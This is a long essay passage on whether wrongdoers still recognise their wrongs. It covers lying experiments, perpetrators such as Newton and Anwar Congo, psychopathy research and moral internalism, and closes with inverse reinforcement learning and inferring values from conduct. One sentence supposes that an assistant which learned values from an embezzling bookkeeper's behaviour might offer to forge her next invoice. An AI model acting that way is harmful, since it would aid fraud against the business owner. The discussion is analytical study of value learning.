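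If people who have embezzled for ten years see less wrong in it than people who have done it once, practice may have changed their minds, or those who never thought it very wrong may have been more likely to continue. To distinguish these explanations, we would have to ask the same people how wrong they think embezzlement is before they start and again later. We would also have to rule out that they had found a good excuse, which can change a person's judgment after one theft or many.

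### Lying about jars of pennies

The best-known experiment on the subject mostly concerns feeling. In 2016, Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro, Dan Ariely and Tali Sharot reported that people tell bigger lies with repetition, and that their brains respond less to the lies as they grow. According to Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, they showed 80 adults photographs of glass jars containing £15 to £35 in pennies. Each participant advised a partner, actually an actor, who had a worse picture and was supposed to guess the amount.

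The partner apparently believed that he and the participant would both earn more if he guessed accurately. But in some rounds the participant secretly earned more if the partner guessed too high. The researchers measured dishonesty by comparing the participant's advice about a jar with what they had said about the same jar when accuracy paid best. They never asked anyone to lie or to admit to lying.

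In the first experiment, 55 participants exaggerated by about £7 on average when this cost their partner money, and by about £13 when it benefited them both. In both cases the exaggerations grew over 60 rounds. Participants hardly exaggerated when it would have cost them money, and those exaggerations didn't grow. In a second experiment, another 25 people told some lies that benefited only their partner, and these lies didn't grow either. In *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, a commentary published alongside the study, Engelmann and Fehr (2016) call the increase "small but gradual".

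Twenty-five of the participants in the first experiment gave their advice in a brain scanner. Garrett and colleagues looked at regions that other studies had linked to emotion, mostly the amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain. A lie of a given size produced a weaker response there later in the session. The more the response dropped from one lie to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow. The researchers had varied the rewards unpredictably from round to round, so people weren't just getting used to the money. Sharot described the process to reporters as "emotional adaptation".

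The behavioural result is limited but fairly convincing, particularly because it appeared in both experiments. The scanner result is weaker. If there were no real effect, a drop in response at least this clear would still appear in about one in 37 such experiments, which isn't very reassuring when only 25 people were scanned.

It is also unclear whether the shrinking response reflected guilt. Engelmann and Fehr say that the link with emotion needs more evidence, such as measurements of bodily arousal and people's own reports of whether their moral standards were falling. Even if the response was emotional, it may not have been guilt. The amygdala also responds to threats, so the response may have reflected nervousness about being caught, which faded when nothing happened.

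*Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review of research on this part of the brain, describes the experiment and goes further, suggesting that the amygdala may encode moral standards and that these standards weaken as dishonesty escalates. But the experiment gives no reason to believe that the participants' standards changed. Someone who exaggerates by £4 in round 5 and by £9 in round 50 may still think that lying to a partner is just as wrong, but mind it less.

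*Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022) found no such escalation in its first experiment, in which people could earn extra money by lying. If anything, their dishonesty declined over time, though this was only a trend and the researchers hadn't set out to test for it. They suggested that the method of payment might explain the difference. Garrett's participants were paid for one round picked at random, whereas theirs were paid for every correct round and so may have got used to the money, which would have made each further lie less tempting. That is possible, but the result also suggests that dishonesty escalates less readily than news coverage of the original experiment implied.

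Some evidence suggests a different reason why small offences lead to larger ones. David Welsh and colleagues reported in 2015 that people cheated more when the temptation grew in small steps than when it came all at once, which they attributed to the excuses people make for small offences. If they are right, gradual wrongdoing affects judgement as well as feeling. The bookkeeper who takes £50 in January can tell herself it is hardly anything, and in February £70 is hardly more than £50. She might never have found an excuse for taking £5,000 on the first day.

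### Work that requires cruelty

Wrongdoing over a few pounds' worth of pennies is minor. For serious wrongdoing, we have to rely on evidence from people whose work required them to kill or hurt others, and that evidence is less clear.

One of the most detailed accounts is Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), a history of a German police battalion in occupied Poland. Most of the men were middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. In July 1942, they shot about 1,500 Jews from the village of Józefów. Afterwards, many of the men were shaken and angry, drank heavily and didn't want to talk about it. Within months, many were killing routinely, and some joked about it over meals. Browning's main sources were interrogations from the 1960s, when the men had a strong motive to tell prosecutors how much the first massacre had upset them, but they are unlikely to have made all of it up.

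The men's feelings clearly changed, but it is harder to say whether their judgement did. Most of those who refused to shoot said they were too weak to do it, and few said the shooting was wrong. They may have been hiding a moral objection from their comrades, or they may have thought, like Himmler, that a stronger man would have gone through with it. If they thought the latter, their distress at Józefów wasn't recognition of a wrong, so they didn't lose any such recognition when the distress faded.

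Slaughterhouse workers present the same difficulty. Karen Victor and Antoni Barnard (2016) interviewed workers in South Africa, who described the shock of their first kill and then getting used to the work. But a person can be horrified by blood without thinking that it's wrong to kill a cow. Medical students also get used to dissecting corpses, and nobody supposes that they have lost a moral insight.

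Michael Osofsky, Albert Bandura and Philip Zimbardo (2005) asked about judgement in a survey of 246 employees of three prisons in the American South. Members of the execution teams were more likely to justify the death penalty and to deny the humanity of the condemned than colleagues who comforted the families or had no part in executions. Killing people may have changed the executioners' minds, or people who were already comfortable with executions may have been the ones who agreed to carry them out.

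John Newton, who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", commanded a slave ship on three voyages between 1750 and 1754. In his abolitionist pamphlet *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade* (1788), he wrote that he knew of no way of making money, not even highway robbery, that tended more directly to "efface the moral sense". He had seen captains torture captives with thumbscrews for hours, and had often heard one captain boast of the thought he had put into making the deaths of rebellious captives as painful as possible. He also repeated a report, which he believed, that a ship's mate had thrown a baby into the sea because its crying kept him awake. Newton thought that such men had once been as kind as anyone else, and that long familiarity with suffering had made them callous.

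Newton described his own case differently. "I never had a scruple upon this head at the time", he wrote, and no friend had ever suggested that he should. If he had no scruples when he started, practice can't have worn them away. He blamed "inattention and interest", which he thought had kept the whole nation from seeing the evil. But he had long found the work disagreeable, and in an earlier memoir, published in 1764, he recalled that the chains and shackles had sometimes shocked him. So he had some of the feeling without the judgement, which is the reverse of the nurse and of the bookkeeper who knows she is stealing but no longer minds.

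Newton's conscience was working in other respects. He had gone through a religious conversion in 1748, before he commanded a slave ship. Other people at the time could see the wrong in slavery that he couldn't. Five years after Newton's last voyage, Smith praised the courage of enslaved Africans and called their European masters "the refuse of the jails of Europe", in the same chapter where he discussed infanticide.

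### Lost, or only unheard?

By 1788, Newton's heart, as he put it, shuddered at the slave trade, but leaving the trade had not been enough to revive his moral sense. He gave up the sea in 1754 because of a sudden illness, not because of any doubts, and in his 1764 memoir he still described slaving as the occupation that Providence had chosen for him. His public change of heart came much later, when other writers had described the trade's cruelties and a campaign against it was under way. If his moral sense could have grown back once he stopped, like the shoots on Ox Mountain without cattle to graze them, it should have recovered more in those first ten years.

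Newton's account is also the testimony of one man, given more than thirty years later. He warned that he could no longer always distinguish what he had seen from what he had heard. By then he was a clergyman who believed that grace had rescued him, so he had an obvious reason to think of his life as blindness followed by sight.

But if Newton's account is roughly true, it counts against the rule Solis finds in Aristotle, that a bad person without regrets is incurable. Newton had no regrets about the trade for years, but later he had many. Solis allows that a catastrophe might occasionally reform an extremely bad person. Newton seems to have needed only better information and time to think about it, though perhaps Aristotle wouldn't have called him vicious.

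A more recent case is Anwar Congo, who took part in the mass killings of supposed communists in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966. In Joshua Oppenheimer's documentary *The Act of Killing* (2012), he cheerfully shows how he used to strangle people with wire and dances the cha-cha on the roof where he did it. He and his friends then act out the murders for the camera, and in one scene he plays a victim. When he watches that scene, he asks whether his victims felt as he did while playing one, and weeps. Near the end of the film, he goes back to the roof and retches.

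Viewers disagree about how much of this was a performance. Congo had acted for the camera throughout, and he knew what sort of ending a film needs. But he also said he had had nightmares about the killings for years, so he may have been more troubled than he looked when dancing. If his reaction was genuine, imagining himself as a victim moved him more than forty years of safety and leisure had. Hutcheson thought contented wrongdoers don't attend to the consequences of their actions, and Congo fits that description quite well.

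Research on memory suggests a possible way to tell whether someone has recovered an old perception or acquired a new one. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he could relearn lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them, even when he could no longer recall them, so something must have remained. Similarly, if the bookkeeper once condemned embezzlement and now shrugs at it, we could see how much it takes to change her mind. If one sentence from the owner about the wages he couldn't pay makes her see at once that it is wrong, she probably never quite lost the judgement. If we have to go through the reasons with her one at a time, as we might with someone who grew up among fraudsters, she is more likely learning it again.

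A break from wrongdoing might help show whether a moral feeling has only faded. When people or animals stop responding to something because it keeps happening, the response usually returns at least partly after a rest. If the bookkeeper takes three months' leave and her stomach turns at the first invoice when she gets back, repetition had probably suppressed the feeling without destroying it. But we would have to rule out that she was only nervous that someone had looked through her ledgers while she was away.

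Neither test would satisfy someone determined to believe that the moral sense never dies. He can always say that a person who hasn't recovered hasn't yet heard the right sentence or rested long enough. This may be true of some people, since an observer who gave up on Newton in 1760 would have been wrong. But as a claim about everyone, it can't be disproved by anything we could observe.

Even a complete recovery of moral judgement doesn't show that a wrongdoer recognised the wrong at the time, because he may have kept the capacity to recognise it without using it. Similarly, a man with cataracts may have healthy retinas, and surgery can often restore his sight in under an hour. In one sense he never lost the capacity to see, but it would be odd to say he had been seeing all along. Nathan's story about the lamb brought David to his senses, so David's capacity was largely intact, but he seems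 to have gone most of a year without applying it to himself.

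## People who seem to know but not to care

Nathan could make David recognize his wrongdoing because David still had a moral sense. Some people may never have had one. Hutcheson doubted that anyone could be indifferent between loyalty and treachery when he had nothing to gain from either. The most likely counterexamples are the people psychologists call psychopaths.

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and guilt, habitual lying, and impulsive, often criminal behaviour. The English physician James Prichard wrote of "moral insanity" in the 1830s, and the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley made a missing moral sense a hallmark of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), which would mean that some people have no moral sense of any kind. A more recent view is that psychopaths can tell right from wrong as well as anyone but don't care.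 If so, whether they have a moral sense depends on whether it is a feeling or an ability to judge.

Most researchers who study psychopathy in prisoners use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. An assessor interviews the prisoner, reads his file and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, for a maximum of 40. North American researchers usually call someone a psychopath if he scores 30 or more, while Europeans often use a cutoff of 25 or 26. Some items concern feelings and dealings with other people, such as callousness and superficial charm, and others concern how he has lived, such as early behaviour problems and living off other people. Only one item is about lack of remorse or guilt, so a man full of remorse could in principle score 38. Outside prisons, researchers mostly use self-report questionnaires and treat psychopathy as a matter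 of degree.

### Hitting a child and talking in class

Young children distinguish two kinds of rule. A four-year-old will usually say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that pulling another child's hair is not all right even with the teacher's permission, because it hurts. Psychologists call the first kind of rule conventional and the second moral.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure hospitals questions like these. The other offenders drew the distinction, but the psychopaths mostly didn't. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair concluded that psychopaths had never developed a separate understanding of morality. Many philosophers have since relied on this small study.

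The result is odd, though, because if the psychopaths thought that moral rules were only conventions, they should have said that hitting is fine when the teacher permits it. Instead, they said that both kinds of act would be wrong whatever the teacher said. Blair suggested that they wanted to look reformed because they hoped for release. If so, their answers reflect what they thought the hospital wanted to hear and give little evidence of whether they could distinguish moral rules from conventions.

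Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, removed the incentive to condemn everything. They told 109 imprisoned offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which ones, so a prisoner who called everything wrong would get half the answers wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the prisoners answered, although IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

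Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the new task asked prisoners to predict what normal people would say. An anthropologist can learn to predict which acts a village will condemn without condemning any herself. Telling the prisoners that half the acts belonged in each category also made the task easier. And prisoners who scored higher on the component of psychopathy that covers shallow emotion and lack of remorse did worse, as we would expect if feeling helps people draw the distinction.

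The first of these points is a good one, but it's hard to see how to avoid the problem. If we ask a prisoner for his own view, he may say whatever will get him out, but asking him about other people's views may tell us nothing about his own.

Failing the moral-conventional test may not mean much in any case. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* describes a 2007 survey in which about 10% of people thought it permissible for a ship's captain to whip a negligent sailor in 2004, while over half thought it permissible for a captain 300 years ago. Whipping hurts, so it should count as a moral matter, yet these ordinary people judged it by local custom. If they can do that and still understand morality, a psychopath who sorts acts unusually may understand it too.

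### Would you push the man?

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, tried moral dilemmas instead. They tested 14 men from a Dutch forensic hospital who counted as psychopaths under a cut-off of 26 on Hare's checklist, 23 other offenders from the hospital, and 35 men with no convictions. Each man read 21 stories like the trolley problems, some about causing harm at a distance and some about causing it with one's own hands. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance, and the groups did not differ significantly. In a separate stress test, the psychopaths' stress hormones had not risen significantly, while the other men's had. Cima and colleagues inferred that normal moral judgement doesn't require normal emotion, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

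That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence. With groups of 14 and 35, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a very large difference, around nine-tenths of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The stories were also unlike most crimes. A man can be willing to push one person to save five without being ignorant of right and wrong, and someone who refuses may still see no harm in fraud. Three of the stories were about hurting someone for one's own benefit, which is closer to what the bookkeeper does. All three groups were less willing to do this than to hurt someone for the sake of others, but three stories and 14 psychopaths provide little evidence.

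In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy and colleagues asked 102 French students both whether an action was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable. This supports the idea of knowing without caring better than Cima's result does, because it shows that judgement and choice can diverge in the same people. But the participants were students, most of them women, and very few of them can have resembled the men in the Dutch hospital.

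To check that the psychopaths weren't lying, Cima and colleagues gave everyone a questionnaire that asked, for example, how important it is not to steal. The psychopaths scored 276 on average, against 286 for the men without convictions and 290 for the other offenders. These differences, too, could be due to chance. The questionnaire is a strange way to detect lying, since anyone who wants to look decent knows to say that not stealing is important.

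*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a weak correlation, 0.14, between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. With a correlation that small, we would expect only about 55% of the participants in the top half for psychopathy to also be in the top half for unusual moral answers. Cima's study would have had roughly a one in seven chance of detecting an effect of this size, so its failure to find one doesn't conflict with the pooled result.

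The true figure may be even lower. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, as we would expect if researchers tended not to publish disappointing results, although we can't quite rule out chance. Results also varied widely between studies. For questions about how people reason, as opposed to what they would do in a dilemma, the correlation was 0.10 and not reliably different from zero.

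A low correlation is reassuring only if the tests measure moral understanding, and some of them barely do. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the unusual answer, so a utilitarian philosopher would appear to have a moral deficit. They also list only about a tenth of their participants as coming from prisons or psychiatric institutions. The pooled result is therefore good evidence that people somewhat more callous than their neighbours judge the test cases much as their neighbours do, but weaker evidence about extremely callous people, who would matter most to Hutcheson.

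### Where the answers do differ

More specific questions have produced larger differences. In a second, smaller analysis, Marshall and colleagues looked at what people consider relevant when deciding whether something is wrong. People with higher psychopathy scores tended to give less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and unfair treatment (−0.17). Their concern for loyalty to their own group was barely lower (−0.07). Shaftesbury's loyal ruffian would fit this pattern rather well. But the correlation for harm shows only that people with higher scores tend to care less about it, so it doesn't establish that anyone has the complete indifference Hutcheson had asked for.

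*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which people high in psychopathy judged it more acceptable to frighten someone, though their judgements about physically injuring someone were nearly normal. Perhaps anyone can learn that it is bad to break someone's bones, but it is harder to see what is wrong with a threat if you barely respond to other people's fear. If so, some moral judgements depend more on feeling than others do.

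A person may also know what other people condemn and disagree with them, a possibility that "knowing but not caring" leaves out. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked American online workers either whether they found an action acceptable or whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy have a somewhat different idea of what society accepts and also different standards of their own. When someone with such standards says that a fraud is fine, he has no private judgement that it is wrong. Shaftesbury would have called his moral sense corrupt, and the persistence claim would be false of him for that kind of act.

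Sinnott-Armstrong, who helped run the forced-choice test, has since argued in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that even if psychopaths can sort the acts correctly, they state moral rules without appreciating them, and so don't make moral judgements in the sense that other people do. He points to experiments in which prisoners saw words such as "murder" flash up before responding to something else. For most prisoners, the word set off a negative reaction in under a second, too fast to control or easily fake. For prisoners high in psychopathy, words for moral wrongs had little or no such effect, although other unpleasant things still did.

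If the finding is solid, it is the closest thing we have to a measurement of the feeling Hutcheson described. But Sinnott-Armstrong gives no numbers in this summary, so it is hard to say how many of these prisoners lacked the reaction entirely. It is also doubtful that a missing reaction means a missing judgement. An accountant may feel no flash of horror at the words "tax evasion" and still be quite sure that it is wrong.

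### Is there a condition to study?

All of this assumes that the checklist picks out people who lack moral feeling. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks it doesn't. As Sackris reports, Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed behavioural studies of diagnosed psychopaths in 2020 and found no consistent, well-replicated evidence that they lack conscience, remorse or empathy, or that their moral judgement is impaired. Reviews of brain scans have been similarly disappointing. In most studies of the amygdala, which Blair had linked to psychopathy, researchers found no such link. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen argues that people diagnosed as psychopaths are not meaningfully more dangerous than other criminals or psychologically different from them, and that courts should stop using the diagnosis.

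This would be especially surprising for remorse, because lack of remorse is on the checklist. But an assessor has to infer it from an interview and a file. A prisoner who is angry about his sentence, or who considers his remorse private, may get two points for lacking it. If assessors often make this mistake, a group of high scorers will include many men who do feel remorse, and researchers who compare them with other prisoners will find little difference in remorse.

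Larsen's criticism removes the best-known evidence that some people have no moral feeling, which helps anyone who thinks that everyone has a moral sense. But it also undermines the claim that people can make normal moral judgements without feeling. If the 14 men in the Dutch hospital had ordinary moral feelings, their ordinary answers don't show how people judge without them. Their flat response in the stress test is weak evidence that they lacked those feelings, since a man can stay calm in front of an audience and still be sick with guilt about his brother.

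Larsen hasn't ruled out that some people lack moral feeling. A poor test for a rare condition may flag many people who don't have it and few who do, and a comparison of group averages can easily miss two or three men who are truly indifferent. To show that such people exist, researchers would have to study individuals repeatedly and in several ways, instead of comparing everyone above a cut-off with everyone below it.

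### The amoralist and the sensible knave

Suppose a bookkeeper embezzles money using false invoices. She says that embezzlement is wrong, gives good reasons, and can tell it apart from an honest mistake in the ledger. But she has never felt any reluctance to do it, for her own sake or anyone else's. Does she recognise that her false invoices are wrong?

Philosophers have argued for decades about an imaginary figure like her, whom they call the amoralist. *Motivational internalists* think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motive not to do it. Greed may easily defeat that motive, so a thief can still believe that theft is wrong, but on this view someone with no such motive doesn't sincerely believe it. *Externalists* think that judgement and motive are separate. They think a person who judges that theft is wrong will be moved not to steal only if she also wants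 to avoid doing wrong, as most people do and the amoralist doesn't.

Internalism has some intuitive appeal. If a friend told us he now believed eating meat was wrong, and then ordered a steak without hesitation or regret, we would wonder whether he meant it. Externalists such as David Brink reply that we can easily imagine someone who makes moral judgements and isn't moved by them, so being moved can't be part of what it means to make a moral judgement.

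The English philosopher R. M. Hare (not the checklist's author) suggested that such a person uses the word "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean "what other people call wrong". Michael Smith later compared her to a woman blind from birth who has learned to name colours reliably using a machine. She says "red" whenever a sighted person would, but it isn't obvious that she judges things to be red as they do. Neither externalists, who would say she does, nor internalists, who would say she doesn't, can simply assume their answer.

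Smith also thought the link between judgement and motive can fail when someone is not fully rational. A severely depressed nurse may believe she ought to answer a patient's bell but feel no inclination to get up. Allowing for such cases makes internalism more plausible, but it also means an internalist could accept that a psychopath knows right from wrong without caring, by treating the psychopath as another person in whom the link fails.

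The psychological evidence can't settle the dispute by itself, because each side can redescribe it. If a man calls an act wrong but doesn't care, an externalist can say that he has made a moral judgment without being motivated by it, while a stricter internalist can say that his indifference shows he isn't really judging. Levy proposes a testable prediction that avoids this problem. He predicts that psychopaths will *deny* that some moral rules bind them, if someone asks the right questions and they have nothing to gain by lying. This doesn't require inferring from their lack of motivation that they have no moral beliefs. Someone who only tracks how other people use the word "wrong" should also have trouble with cases on which nobody has yet expressed a view, and should rarely conclude that nearly everyone else is mistaken.

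Hume's sensible knave, who cheats only when it is safe, is a more practical version of the same problem. He probably wouldn't score very high on Hare's checklist, because he is patient and has no criminal record. Hume answered him mostly by appealing to feeling. Honest people value their peace of mind and the knowledge that they have acted with integrity, and their hearts rebel at the thought of treachery. If the knave's heart doesn't rebel, Hume wrote, he has "lost a considerable motive to virtue", and we should expect him to behave accordingly.

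Hume said that the knave had lost a motive, not that he could no longer tell what was unjust. But Hume also thought that moral approval is a feeling, which makes it difficult to explain how a man with no such feelings could tell. Hume gave part of an answer in his earlier *Treatise*, where he noticed that we feel more warmly towards a good servant than towards a hero of ancient Rome, yet we don't say that the servant is the better man. We correct our language even when our feelings don't change. So someone may judge without feeling anything at that moment, including someone whose feelings have worn away with practice. It is harder to see how a person could learn to correct feelings he had never had, since he could only copy the corrected language of other people.

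### What can survive without feeling

Such a person is even harder to fit into Hutcheson's theory than into Hume's. In his view, people get the idea of moral goodness only through the moral sense, so a bookkeeper who had never felt approval or disapproval would lack the idea. She could learn that other people dislike fraud, that courts punish it and that it ruins firms, but she would be like the blind woman with the machine. If she exists, she has no moral sense of Hutcheson's kind that could persist while she steals.

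On Reid's view, she may still have the faculty, because her judgement that the invoices are wrong could be true and well founded whatever she feels. Butler could say that her conscience still has authority but no strength, though he might have added that it lacks the half that belongs to the heart.

Even if this defence is right, a person without moral feeling may have learned her moral judgements from teachers, laws and other people's reactions. Levy allows that psychopaths might learn moral rules by a route that doesn't involve empathy. If that is how she knows that fraud is wrong, the knowledge that survives in her is learned, and it doesn't support the claim that people are born with a moral sense.

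The evidence best fits a modest version of the persistence claim. Most people who score high for psychopathy, including most of the prisoners researchers have tested, can say which ordinary acts are wrong, and do so about as accurately as other people of similar intelligence. In that sense, they still recognise wrongs. It is less certain that they believe what they say, and some of them probably disagree with the rest of us about threats or fraud. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that every wrongdoer privately feels the wrong in what he does. It doesn't quite refute that claim either, since Larsen may be right that many supposed psychopaths feel as much remorse as anyone. But anyone who claims that *everyone* has a moral sense made of feeling would need to explain Sinnott-Armstrong's prisoners, and their ability to pass a test on the rules doesn't show that they have such feelings.

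## Learning one person's values when conduct and conscience disagree

It is hard to tell what someone values if she says fraud is wrong but feels nothing about it, or if she feels terrible about fraud and commits it every month. Economists have long avoided this problem by looking at what people choose. Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference assumes that shoppers buy what they want, so economists can infer what they want from what they buy. Applied to the bookkeeper with the false invoices, the theory would imply that she values stealing. Computer programs that learn values from behaviour usually rest on a similar assumption, and an assistant that had learned from her this way might offer to forge the next invoice.

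### Working back from conduct to values

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward function, which gives every outcome a score, and the program finds out by trial and error how to score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way. It starts from someone's conduct and estimates the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. The method goes roughly like this:

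1. List the situations the person can be in, the actions open to her in each, and what each action is likely to lead to.
2. Assume some rule by which her values produce her actions, for example that she always picks the best option.
3. Take one candidate set of values and work out what she would do if she had them.
4. Compare this with what she actually did, and make the candidate more or less probable accordingly.
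5. Do the same for other candidates, and keep those that fit best.

Once a machine has estimated a person's values, it can use them to act for her in situations where nobody has watched her. This is the main advantage of learning her values over copying her behaviour. A program that has learned that a driver cares about speed and safety can cope with a new road, but one that has only memorised how she turns the wheel can't.

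Most of the trouble comes from the assumption in step 2. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe how this assumption changed. The first algorithms looked for values under which the person's conduct was better than every alternative. In 2006, researchers began to allow for conduct slightly worse than the best available. Since 2008, most have assumed that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they are more likely to choose better options but sometimes slip. This allows for the bookkeeper typing the wrong amount by mistake, but not for her doing it month after month while thinking she shouldn't.

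### The bookkeeper in numbers

Suppose the bookkeeper has had 100 month-ends at which she could enter a false invoice, and has done so at 70 of them. For a yes-or-no choice, the standard rule is logistic:

probability of taking the money = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × v))

Here *v* is how much more she values taking the money than leaving it, and *s* is her sensitivity, or how reliably she chooses the option she values more. With a sensitivity of 0 she chooses at random, and with a very high one she almost always chooses the option she values more. If we set the sensitivity to 1, *v* is the natural logarithm of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.85. So one possible explanation is that she is content to steal and puts a net value of 0.85 on taking the money.

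But she could also be a tempted thief. Suppose she values taking the money at −2 because she thinks it's wrong, but feels a temptation worth 2.85 when the bills are due. The sum is again 0.85, so she again takes the money 70% of the time. A value of −10 and a temptation of 10.85 would produce the same behavior.

Watching her for longer would give us a better estimate of the total, but it wouldn't show how the total divides into value and temptation. With 100 month-ends, the total could easily be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.3. With 10,000, we could narrow it to between 0.80 and 0.89. We could even suppose that her sensitivity is −1, so that she tends to do whatever she values less. A value of −0.85 would then fit the 70 thefts perfectly.

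### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can't rule out a sensitivity of −1 just by preferring simpler explanations, even though that value sounds implausible. They model a person as her values plus a "planner", which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases and weaknesses. They also make the learner's task as easy as possible by assuming it knows what she would do in every situation.

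Even then, her behaviour is compatible with any values at all, because any values can be paired with a planner that ignores them and produces exactly what she does. A machine that acts on the wrong values can do a lot of damage. Using an earlier theorem, they showed that whatever the machine does, its conduct will be at least half as bad as the worst possible by some set of values she might have.

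Scientists face this kind of problem all the time, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they usually deal with it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the explanation. Consider four explanations of the bookkeeper's behaviour:

- In each situation she values doing exactly what she then does, and does it.
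- She values nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- In each situation she values everything except what she then does, and always picks what she values least.
- She dislikes stealing and likes comfort, gives in more easily when bills are due, half believes that she is borrowing, and so on.

Most people would accept only the last explanation. But given a full description of her behaviour, a programmer could write any of the other three in a few extra lines, while the last needs a long list of facts about how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of anyone's planner would have to include thousands of such oddities, so a learner that prefers short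 explanations will tend to choose one of the bad ones.

They admit that this part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody can write down the acceptable explanation and measure it. Another part is better supported. If you take any explanation you find convincing and reverse both the values and the planner, the result predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer, because it needs only a couple of extra minus signs. So we can't use simplicity to tell a person who loves honesty from one who hates it.

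Looking inside the person's head would help only if we knew what its parts represented. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, has a strong hand, and calls his bet. She may want his money and think that her cards will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, provided we knew that the part labelled "cards" really represented cards. Brains don't have labels, so it is hard to tell whether a response in a liar's amygdala is guilt or nerves.

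Yet every day people work out what others value, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. An example would be that someone who sobs after doing something probably didn't want to do it.

### What guilt and verdicts could add

Suppose the bookkeeper is equally likely to be a contented thief or a tempted one. Her 70 thefts are equally probable either way, so they leave the probability at 50%, but her reactions can change it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of tempted thieves feel guilty even when they are quite safe, and that a tenth of contented ones feel something similar. Suppose also that 90% of tempted thieves would anonymously condemn the same theft by a stranger, compared with 60% of contented ones. If the bookkeeper does both, and we treat the two reactions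 as independent, the odds that she is tempted rise to 5 × 1.5, or 7.5 to 1, a probability of about 88%. Learning that she hid the invoices would add very little, since both kinds of thief do that.

However, these percentages depend on an assumption about how reactions are connected to values. If we think guilt only reflects how strictly her parents raised her, it is equally likely in both kinds of thief, and the probability drops to 60%. If we think contented thieves are the ones who feel guilty, perhaps because guilt is part of the thrill, it drops to about 23%. We can't tell from her behaviour which assumption is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to everything she does, including confessing and crying.

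If the persistence claim is true, a thief's unease is probably a sign that she recognises the wrong. But someone can recognise a wrong without caring about it. To infer that she values not stealing, we also need something like Butler's view that conscience has authority over her other motives even when she acts against it. Many people would accept that about themselves, but it is a view about which part of a person determines what she values, and no experiment on the bookkeeper could establish it.

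A learner that assumed an innate moral sense survives wrongdoing would wrongly infer that a robber who sincerely thinks his victims deserve to be robbed secretly dislikes robbery. It would also misread Huckleberry Finn's guilt about helping Jim escape. A program that helped Huck follow the rule he felt he was breaking would send Jim back to Miss Watson.

Fading guilt causes a different mistake. Suppose the bookkeeper felt sick over her first invoice and feels nothing over her fortieth, though she steals as often as ever. A program that infers her values from her feelings would estimate that the value she places on theft had risen from −2 to about 0, and that the temptation had shrunk from 2.85 to 0.85. That may be right, but if only the feeling has worn off, neither number has changed. It would be sensible to give her early reactions more weight than her later ones.

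Every other kind of evidence also depends on an assumption that is false for some people.

| Learning from | What the bookkeeper provides | What we have to assume | Who breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 70 thefts in 100 chances | Apart from random slips, she does what she values | Anyone who acts against her own judgement |
| Stated judgements | She calls a stranger's theft wrong | She means it, and would say the same of her own | Hypocrites, and David before Nathan spoke to him |
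| Emotional reactions | Unease when she is quite safe | She feels bad only about what she is really against | Huck, and people whose feelings have faded |
| Reflection | What she says after adding up the money and thinking about the owner | Thinking brings her closer to her own values | People who think in order to find excuses |

### Doughnuts and temptation

Some researchers have tried to include weakness of will in their models of how people plan. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) starts with the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes he could quit and regrets smoking. A program that treats people's lapses as random errors could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

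They modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which means dividing the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures how impatient the person is. With *k* = 1, \$100 today is worth 100 and \$110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the \$100. If the choice is between \$100 in 30 days and \$110 in 31, the values are about 3.2 and 3.4, so she prefers to wait for the \$110, but when the thirtieth day arrives she switches to the \$100.

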